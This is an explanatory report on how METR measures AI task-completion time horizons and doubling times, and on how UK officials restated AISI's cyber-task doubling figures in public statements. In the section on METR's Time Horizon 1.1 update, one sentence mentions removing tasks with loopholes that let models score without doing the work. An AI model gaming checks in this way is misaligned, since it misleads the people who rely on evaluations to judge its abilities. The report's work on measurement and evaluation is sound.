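# Measurements of AI task length in official statements and policy debate

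## How AI task length is measured and how a doubling time is calculated

An AI model's time horizon measures how long a task the model can complete, where a task's length is the time a human expert needs for it. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and reported that the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months. Governments soon cited the finding. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, says the length of tasks that AI can successfully complete has been "doubling every 7 months for the past 6 years".

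To judge a claim about how fast AI task length doubles, a reader needs to know what counts as a task, whose working time is used to measure its length, how often a model must succeed, and how the doubling time in months is calculated from test results.

### The tasks and the people timed on them

METR starts from a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks that it gives to every model. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), drew 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each set at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which take people between one and 30 seconds. It needed these short tasks because the oldest models in the study, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), could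 not complete longer ones.

The shortest task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data between two formats, working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip. Software scores the answer to every task automatically.

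A task's human baseline is the recorded time that skilled people took to do it. For the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. On HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks, using a special timer because a few seconds of overhead would have been longer than a two-second task itself. In total, people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours.

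A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half, so one very slow worker distorts the geometric mean less. For RE-Bench, everyone had eight hours to do as well as possible, so Kwa and colleagues fixed the length at eight hours and used the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours as the pass mark. For 21 HCAST tasks with no successful attempts, they used researchers' estimates, which is one of several reasons to doubt the timings.

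### From test results to a time horizon

The models then attempt the same tasks. Each one runs inside a scaffold, a program that lets it issue commands, read the output and try again until it submits an answer or uses up its allowance. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, they set the success threshold at human level, so a run that got most of the way to that level counted as a failure.

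AI models' success rates fall steadily as tasks take people longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement accompanying the paper, reports that the models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. The relation is clearest when human time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from one hour to two. Across all the models, a straight line on that scale accounts for 83% of the variation in success rates between tasks.

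For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to this record:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human. The fitting procedure chooses h and β for each model so that the curve matches its successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives it an even chance of success. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls around h as tasks get longer. METR also gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, so that a large group of similar tasks cannot dominate the result.

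For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in the original study and an estimated 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes. These two figures imply a β very close to 1 (using natural logarithms), and when β is 1 the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t). The model's estimated chance of success then falls gradually, with no sharp cutoff, from about 94% on a four-minute task to 50% on a 59-minute task and 11% on an eight-hour task.

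The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this by refitting METR's later data with a curve that was free to bend. The fitted curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. On their reading, a model can move much more easily from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curve also predicted results left out of the fitting better than METR's did. The correction mostly affects models from 2023 and 2024, whose horizons fell in the flat stretch. METR's assumption holds reasonably well for horizons of several hours.

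### What the horizon is not

A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long an AI can work unattended. METR explains this in the first answer on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new measurements. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so it may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. METR does not use agents' completion times in the calculation, and it does not report them, because they depend heavily on which company's servers run the model.

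An agent can run all weekend on repetitive work without having a long time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is one that people can't easily split up, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes the next fault.

*METR Time Horizons*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, contains a subtler error. It first describes a model's score as the length of the longest task the model can complete, then explains the method correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed some tasks of more than four hours, but its time horizon was one hour. If the longest completed task set the score, a single lucky run could multiply it.

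METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor, not for an employee who already knows the job. Misreadings of task length seem to be widespread. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review's remark that people often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complex.

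### From two horizons to a doubling time

The doubling time is the number of months in which the horizon of the best available models doubles. If that time is T and the growth is steady, then after m months a horizon of h₁ has become h₂ = h₁ × 2^(m/T). Taking logarithms and solving for T gives

T = (months elapsed × ln 2) / ln(later horizon / earlier horizon)

The horizons used to calculate a doubling time have to come from the same version of the task suite. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. Comparing a figure from the old suite with one from the new suite would count part of that increase as progress.

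In the enlarged version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes. Anthropic released them nine months apart, in February and November 2025. The later horizon is 5.33 times the earlier one, and the natural logarithm of 5.33 is 1.67, so

T = (9 × 0.693) / 1.67 = 3.7 months

The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate is poor because it rests on only two measurements, both of them rough. METR's 95% confidence interval is 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Using the high end of the first range and the low end of the second gives a doubling time of 13 months, while using the opposite ends gives two months. These extremes overstate the uncertainty somewhat, because a task suite that is too easy or too hard shifts both models' results in the same direction, but the spread is still wide.

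The choice of pair matters even more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which the course page *AI Doubling Rate* dates to 14 March and 6 November 2023, have horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes in METR's enlarged data, which gives a doubling time of about 16 years. In the original data their horizons are 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, which gives 12 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR staff member Cotra (2026), compares Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, to Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. That pair implies a doubling every two months. Cotra declined to take the 12 hours literally because the interval around it ran from 5.3 hours, which would mean hardly any progress, to 66 hours.

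METR avoids this by fitting one line through all the frontier models, meaning those that were at or near the best available when they came out. It plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and finds the straight line that passes closest to the points:

log(horizon) = a + b × release date

With natural logarithms, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope b. A straight line on such a chart means that the horizon doubles in the same number of months throughout, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. One unusually good or bad result changes the slope only a little. Nguyen and Fithian criticize METR's estimates but do not dispute the exponential pattern. They point out that it comes from the data rather than the method, because release dates are not used to estimate the horizons.

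The doubling time still depends on the start date chosen for the fit. METR used its enlarged data to calculate a doubling time of 196 days (about 6.5 months) for models since 2019, 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (about 2.9 months) for models since 2024. The fit for models since 2019 uses older measurements for the earliest ones. The 3.7 months calculated from the pair of Claude models is within this range but matches none of the three figures, as expected, because it covers nine months of one company's releases. A doubling time is therefore hard to interpret unless the period it covers is stated. The White House sentence states its period, but Newsroom America gives four months as the finding of the original chart. That figure is close to the later fit for models since 2023 and well below the seven months that METR announced in March 2025.

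Unlike the horizons it is calculated from, the doubling time does not change if all the human times are wrong by the same factor. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice too long, but the ratio between any two would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic timing error of plausible size changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time would change if the timings were wrong by a different factor for long tasks than for short ones. Without more data from METR, ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such bias, that stronger workers did the harder tasks.

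### What a doubling time means in a year

Doubling times are hard to compare by eye, because a small change in months can be a large change in growth. The conversion is

growth in one year = 2^(12 / T)

*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, rounds the doubling time to six months to keep the sums simple, which makes the horizon quadruple every year. *AI cyber threats*, an April 2026 letter to business leaders from the UK ministers Kendall and Jarvis, cites an assessment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, that capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. A slightly shorter doubling time of 3.6 months would mean tenfold growth in a year.

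| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to grow tenfold | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 27 months | AISI's earlier rate, in Kendall and Jarvis |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 23 months | METR's original result, in Kwa and colleagues |
| 4 months | 8 times | 13 months | AISI's later rate, in Kendall and Jarvis |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 12 months | Example for comparison |

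Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. The ministers' move from eight months to four doubles the rate of growth on a logarithmic scale, and raises the yearly increase in task length from nearly threefold to eightfold. The gap widens with time. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies task length by 11, compared with about 100 for a 3.6-month doubling time.

### The original result and its forecast

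The March 2025 paper covered 11 frontier models, from GPT-2, with a horizon of about two seconds, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of around 50 minutes according to the abstract and a fitted value of 59 minutes in the body. An exponential trend fitted to all 11 gave a doubling time of 212 days, or seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by randomly resampling their task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitting the trend each time. The exponential fitted the data very well, while a straight line and a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date both fitted badly. With so few models, they saw little point in trying anything more elaborate. A revised version added OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes, and shortened the doubling time to 207 days. Kwa and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning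 conference.

The paper also projected when the horizon would reach one month, counted as 167 working hours. It chose a month partly because a new employee starts to be useful after roughly that long. Going from 59 minutes to 167 hours is a factor of 170, or about seven and a half doublings. At seven months each, these would take a little over four years from early 2025. The paper's central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Using only the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028, but that trend was based on only six models, and the paper placed much less confidence in it.

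The forecast depended on the trend continuing and on results from METR's tasks carrying over to real software work. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to these two conditions, but the published interval does not account for either. The forecast is for a system that would succeed half the time at month-long software tasks. They thought that even this might transform society, but they did not equate it with a machine that can do any job a person can do in a month.

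Such a forecast depends most on the doubling time. METR calculated that if its measurements of task length were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival date would move by only about two years, because a factor of ten is just over three doublings. Kwa and colleagues started from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, and calculated that with a doubling time of 218 days, AI would reach a one-month horizon in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon added 0.6 years to that figure, while doubling the doubling time added 4.8 years.

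## How the estimate moved from seven months to under four

METR announced a doubling time of seven months in March 2025. By November 2026 the figure in the news was 3.6 months. The fall has two main causes. Models released since 2023 have improved faster than earlier ones, so a line fitted only to recent models is steeper. METR also changed its tasks, and the new tasks gave shorter horizons for older models and longer horizons for newer ones. For most of that period, an official could have correctly quoted any of several figures, as long as they said which years it covered.

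### March to November 2025

On 19 March 2025, Kwa and colleagues published their main estimate, that AI task length was doubling every seven months. They added that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months or so, but they put little weight on this. METR's best estimate that spring was therefore seven months, and an official who said four would have been presenting a tentative remark as a finding.

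The models released in 2025 made the faster rate more credible. On 20 August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for the year to date, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. That was roughly 50% faster than the long-run rate, but slower than some people had argued. They thought AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by that summer, but GPT-5, released in August, reached only a little over two hours.

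METR kept using its original tasks for models released up to November 2025. By then, results on those tasks gave a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. METR first presented these figures together in January 2026, but they show that the faster rate appeared before METR changed any tasks. The 109-day figure equals 3.6 months, the same doubling time that news outlets reported in November 2026.

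### Time Horizon 1.1

On 29 January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged version of its task suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. All the new tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks after the original paper. The tasks it removed or altered generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

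METR also moved its tests to Inspect, open-source evaluation software that AISI developed, and retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes, so METR kept their old results for the long-run trend. The doubling time for that trend stayed at 196 days. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131 (95% interval 107 to 161). For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

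The recent trend steepened because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The new software contributed little to the change. When METR ran OpenAI's o3 on the new tasks, it measured horizons of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval shows how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so their results should agree more closely than the interval suggests. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it added them without a rigid selection rule, but it considers the new suite better overall. Starting the fit in 2023 instead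 of 2019 took 31 days off the doubling time, and changing the test suite took off another 34.

### Why one set of results gives two rates

If growth speeds up partway through a period, a straight line fitted to the whole period has a slope between the early rate and the late one. In METR's results, GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in early 2019, and the first version of GPT-4 had one of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. That is 6.7 doublings in just over four years, or one every seven months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, another 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every five months. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, the average is one doubling every six months.

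METR's fits through all the frontier models also differ because they cover different periods. The long-run figure correctly describes average growth since 2019, and the figure for models since 2023 correctly describes growth since then. The more recent figure is the better guide to the current pace, though it depends on fewer models and on the choice of start date. METR published no confidence interval for the fit since 2024.

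The choice of doubling time makes a large difference even over one year. On 14 January 2026, two weeks before Time Horizon 1.1 was released, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because the recent rate might be faster. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a doubling time of 131 days gives about 45 hours for the same date.

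Some news reports continued to use the seven-month figure. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), published on 25 February, reported that AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. The number was defensible because METR itself still rounded its long-run figure to seven months. But the sentence was in the present tense and did not specify a period, and since January METR's estimate for recent models had been a little over four months.

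### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its success curves, which it explained in an analysis published on 20 March (METR, 2026). When choosing each model's horizon h and slope β, the program had subtracted a penalty that grew with β², which made every curve a little too shallow. Strong models pass most of the tasks, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too long. Weak models' horizons tended to come out too short. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

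The mistake had the opposite effect on the 80% horizons of strong models, which were too short. The 80% horizon depends on the same two numbers:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. When β is 0.8, it is less than a fifth.

A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the 131-day rate. The correction therefore affects quoted horizons in hours much more than the quoted doubling time. METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page on 20 February, so anyone who copied that model's horizon during the next 11 days got a figure calculated with the faulty method.

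### Claude Opus 4.6 and saturation

After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the suite was close to saturation, the point at which models solve nearly all of a test's tasks and the test can no longer measure their ability. METR needs plenty of tasks around and beyond the length at which a model fails half the time to estimate that length. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none over 30 hours.

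METR computes its interval by refitting the curve to random draws of tasks. If a draw includes many of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the horizon comes out at a few hours. If it includes hardly any, the curve is still above 50% at the longest task, so the horizon is extrapolated. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task in the suite. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate, which is too wide to determine whether Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend or behind it.

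A few tasks can change the figure a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to seven hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate.

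In another check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved on the model's real record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. Across those it considered reasonable, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. Most of them shortened recent 50% horizons, so the 12-hour estimate was probably somewhat high.

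Errors in the human times bias the estimate in the same direction. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses at a task's length are within a factor of four of the true value. With errors this large, the tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length the researchers overestimated. When METR tried to correct for this, the best models' horizons fell by around 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

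In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) warned on 2 April that the chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. METR (2026) reported on 9 June that it had tested Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and that these were not enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged the model roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic.

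By the autumn, METR was assessing new models without a time horizon. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks over ten working days. It called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) explained in its summary of 9 November that it based that judgment mainly on one task, a contest in training a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic had told it. During the summer of 2026, an official could still quote the doubling times from January, but METR had no reliable figure in hours for the best models.

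### The update of November 2026

METR published its next estimate on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended work to the suite, along with tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information in reporting that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, close to what the post-2023 trend had implied. Faisal puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

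The update does not give a start date for that figure, so readers can't tell from it whether progress has sped up since January. In Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time was 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. The trend has therefore sped up if the new figure covers the years since 2023, but slowed down if it covers only the period since 2024. The update still supports the claim that growth remains exponential on tasks with checkable answers, now that the suite has tasks long enough to test the newest models.

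The longer tasks also made the human completion times less certain. Faisal notes that most of the times in the new suite are estimates. Errors in them would affect the doubling time if they were concentrated in the longest tasks. Two and a half years of growth at 3.6 months per doubling comes to about eight doublings. If the longest tasks took half as long as METR thinks, there would be about seven doublings, and the doubling time would be 4.1 months, still far below the original seven.

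Kinniment and colleagues include a section of robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizons. In October, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended interpreting horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as test suites grow to include longer tasks. ErnestScribbler published an outside reanalysis on 29 November in which counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. Leaving out failures therefore biases the horizons in the opposite direction from overestimating the length of long tasks, which is a reason not to adjust the published horizons for only one of the two.

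The models did worse on the update's tests of judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", an improvement on models from a year earlier, which were "clearly below the bar". Faisal also states that no model cleared the bar, which is hard to reconcile with that rating. The most likely explanation is that the best designs were nearly good enough, but not ones METR would use in its own research.

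In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used LMCA, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, to evaluate Opus 5.5 in September, and the November test probably drew on the same material.

One explanation for the gap is how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which works well in programming and mathematics because software can check the answer. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. METR has only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. A grade such as "borderline above the bar" can't be converted into a doubling time, so the 3.6-month figure doesn't measure how quickly models are improving at this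 kind of work.

The table lists METR's estimates by date of publication. AISI's estimates for cyber tasks are a separate series.

| Date published | Doubling time | Models covered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2025 | 212 days (7 months) | 2019 to early 2025 | 50% |
| 19 March 2025 | 3 to 5 months, tentative | 2024 to early 2025 | 50% |
| 29 January 2026 | 196 days (6.5 months) | 2019 to November 2025 | 50% |
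| 29 January 2026 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 2023 to November 2025 | 50% |
| 29 January 2026 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 2024 to November 2025 | 50% |
| 20 November 2026 | 3.6 months | No start date in Faisal | Not given in Faisal |

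## How UK cyber test results became a warning to businesses

AISI measures time horizons much as METR does, but on cybersecurity tasks. In December 2025 it estimated that these time horizons were doubling roughly every eight months. In their April 2026 letter, Kendall and Jarvis gave the newer figure of four months but wrote of "capabilities" in general, without mentioning the length of cyber tasks. This made AISI's result look broader than it was. But officials and ministers also left out caveats that would have made progress look faster, so they were not simply exaggerating.

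### An upper bound of eight months

The eight-month figure comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute's first public account of two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. Most of the report covers other subjects, such as laboratory biology, the safeguards on chatbots and people's emotional reliance on them. One short passage and one chart cover the doubling time for cyber tasks, which AISI gives as roughly eight months, "as an estimated upper bound".

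AISI's eight-month figure was an upper bound on the doubling time, so the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months, and perhaps more often. AISI does not explain the phrase beside the chart, but the report's appendix suggests one reason. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested later versions and plotted them at the original release date. If the later versions were stronger, the early models look better than they were at release, and a line through all the models rises too slowly.

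The chart uses METR's method and a 50% success rate. AISI based the task lengths on experts' estimates of how long a human expert would need. The tasks that models could complete without human direction grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. Doubling every eight months over those two and a half years would multiply task length by about 13, for example from four and a half minutes to one hour. Growth from ten minutes to one hour would mean doubling only every 11 to 12 months. The endpoints AISI gives in words are therefore consistent with doubling every eight months but too imprecise to establish it.

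AISI's executive summary gives the eight-month doubling time twice. It opens with "Performance in some areas is doubling every eight months", which has no unit and doesn't mention cyber tasks. A later sentence specifies that the length of cyber tasks is doubling, measured by the time a human expert would take. Neither sentence includes the words "upper bound" or a success rate. Anyone who read only the summary would have seen a rate that sounded more exact than the one in the body, and was possibly slower than the true one.

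The plural "areas" also overstates the evidence, because AISI gives a doubling time only for cyber tasks. AISI cites METR's research on mathematics, competitive programming and the use of computers through their screens as evidence that doubling times in other fields are similar, though they may not match exactly. That is a reasonable argument for expecting fast growth elsewhere, but the cyber result is not a measurement of AI as a whole.

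*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's blog post on the main results of the same work, describes progress in cyber through success rates and leaves out the doubling time. Models completed 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. In 2025, AISI tested the first model able to do tasks meant for people with more than ten years' experience. AISI wrote that the trends were not guaranteed to continue, but that people should take seriously the possibility that they would.

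### The press release and the factsheet

The UK government's press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, included the doubling time as a headline finding. Under "Pace of change", officials wrote that the duration of "some cyber tasks" that AI could complete without human direction was roughly doubling every eight months. This is more accurate than the opening of AISI's summary because it specifies cyber tasks and limits the claim to some of them.

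The release omits the upper bound and the success rate. It also doesn't explain that the duration refers to human working time, so readers could make the common mistake of thinking that AI systems ran unattended for that long.

The release does, however, include a paragraph on what the tests cannot show. In it, the government stated that the results came from controlled tests and were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks from AI. In his quoted remarks, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, put evidence ahead of speculation and gave no doubling figure. A company director who read the release would have known that the eight-month figure applied to some cyber tasks under test conditions. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published the same day, contains no doubling time. It explains that officials meant to use AISI's work to inform policy and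 guide their dealings with AI developers.

Press coverage in December followed the release closely. The technology news site DIGIT reported the doubling in almost the same words, including the careful limit to "some cyber tasks". It also repeated the release's mistake, reporting that a model had completed an expert-level task requiring "up to 10 years" of experience. AISI had written that such tasks typically require more than ten years.

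### The open letter of April 2026

On 15 April 2026 Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, published an open letter to business leaders about AI and cyber attacks. Anthropic had announced its Mythos model the week before. AISI, which is part of Kendall's department, had tested Mythos and found it substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. Kendall and Jarvis also cited AISI's assessment that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously".

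In December the government had written about the duration of some cyber tasks, but in the letter ministers wrote about the capabilities of frontier models. The letter's preceding sentence refers to "AI cyber capabilities", and the letter is about cyber threats, so a careful reader could infer that the figure related to cyber. But the ministers then drew a general lesson from it about how fast AI capabilities are increasing. Readers could not learn from the letter that AISI had measured the length of tasks, or that it had based this on how long a human expert would take.

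The ministers also used the figure to look ahead, calling the trajectory clear and telling businesses to plan for a rapid increase in the capabilities of frontier models over the next year. AISI had written in December that its report "should not be read as a forecast", and the government's own press release had made the same point. Ministers can reasonably plan on the assumption that a trend will continue, but they presented their assumption in the letter as if it followed from the tests.

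Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to do three things:

- Discuss cyber risk at the next board meeting and regularly after that, using the government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice, and rehearse the response to a serious incident. They directed smaller firms to a simpler toolkit.
- Obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections against weaknesses such as outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups, and build its requirements into supply chains.
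- Follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend themselves, and sign up to its free Early Warning service.

The ministers acknowledged that the government recommends these same measures against ordinary cyber attacks. The advice would not change if the doubling time were eight months instead of four. The ministers cited the figure to give business leaders a reason to act soon.

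### How the sentence spread

The day after the letter, techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) told members of the trade association for Britain's technology companies that frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with eight previously. The ministers had written that AISI "assess" this, but techUK attributed the finding to "AISI's latest report". The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which members might have taken this to mean, gives a doubling time of eight months.

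Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* attributed the figure to AISI, without mentioning in that sentence that it came from a ministers' letter. It too left out the type of task, the unit and the success rate. The article mistakenly called Kendall the business secretary, and it quoted at length the passage in which the ministers call the trajectory clear.

Neither outlet distorted what the ministers had written. Both were summarising the letter for readers who work in technology, and the surrounding text made clear that it was about cyber attacks. In December, DIGIT printed "some cyber tasks" because the press release did, but the April letter left those words out. A trade journalist with an afternoon to write up a letter is unlikely to restore a qualification that two ministers and their officials removed. Because AI testing methods are obscure, most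 readers will take the wording of the official document as the finding itself.

### AISI's own account in May

The following month, AISI disclosed in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that in February 2026 it had "internally estimated" a doubling time of 4.7 months for the length of cyber tasks. The estimate covered the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

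The 4.7-month doubling time is estimated at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the 50% in the December chart. The change of standard does not explain the faster doubling, because AISI's November estimate was eight months at either rate. But time horizons are shorter at the stricter rate. AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. This is consistent with the December chart, where the best models of mid-2025 had 50% horizons of over an hour. If success falls with task length as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in METR's tests, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 64 minutes.

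AISI attached several caveats to the result. The tasks come from its "narrow cyber suite", which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. They cover only some of the abilities a real attack requires. AISI had timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. Those estimates could be too high or too low. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, with the longest at 12 hours, and these six had few human timings. A few unusually easy or hard long tasks could therefore considerably shift the horizons of the strongest models.

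AISI also fitted its curve to a small number of models, so it tested how much the result depended on each one by leaving out one model at a time and recalculating. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounts for the result. The full uncertainty is wider than this range, because the test doesn't measure errors in the task lengths, which affect every model in the fit. AISI described the exponential curve as an imperfect model and wrote that it "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

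The tests made the models look weaker than they were because AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In larger simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. AISI also used a simple scaffold. In December it had reported that a better scaffold raised one model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points and could match the older scaffold's results with about 13% of the tokens.

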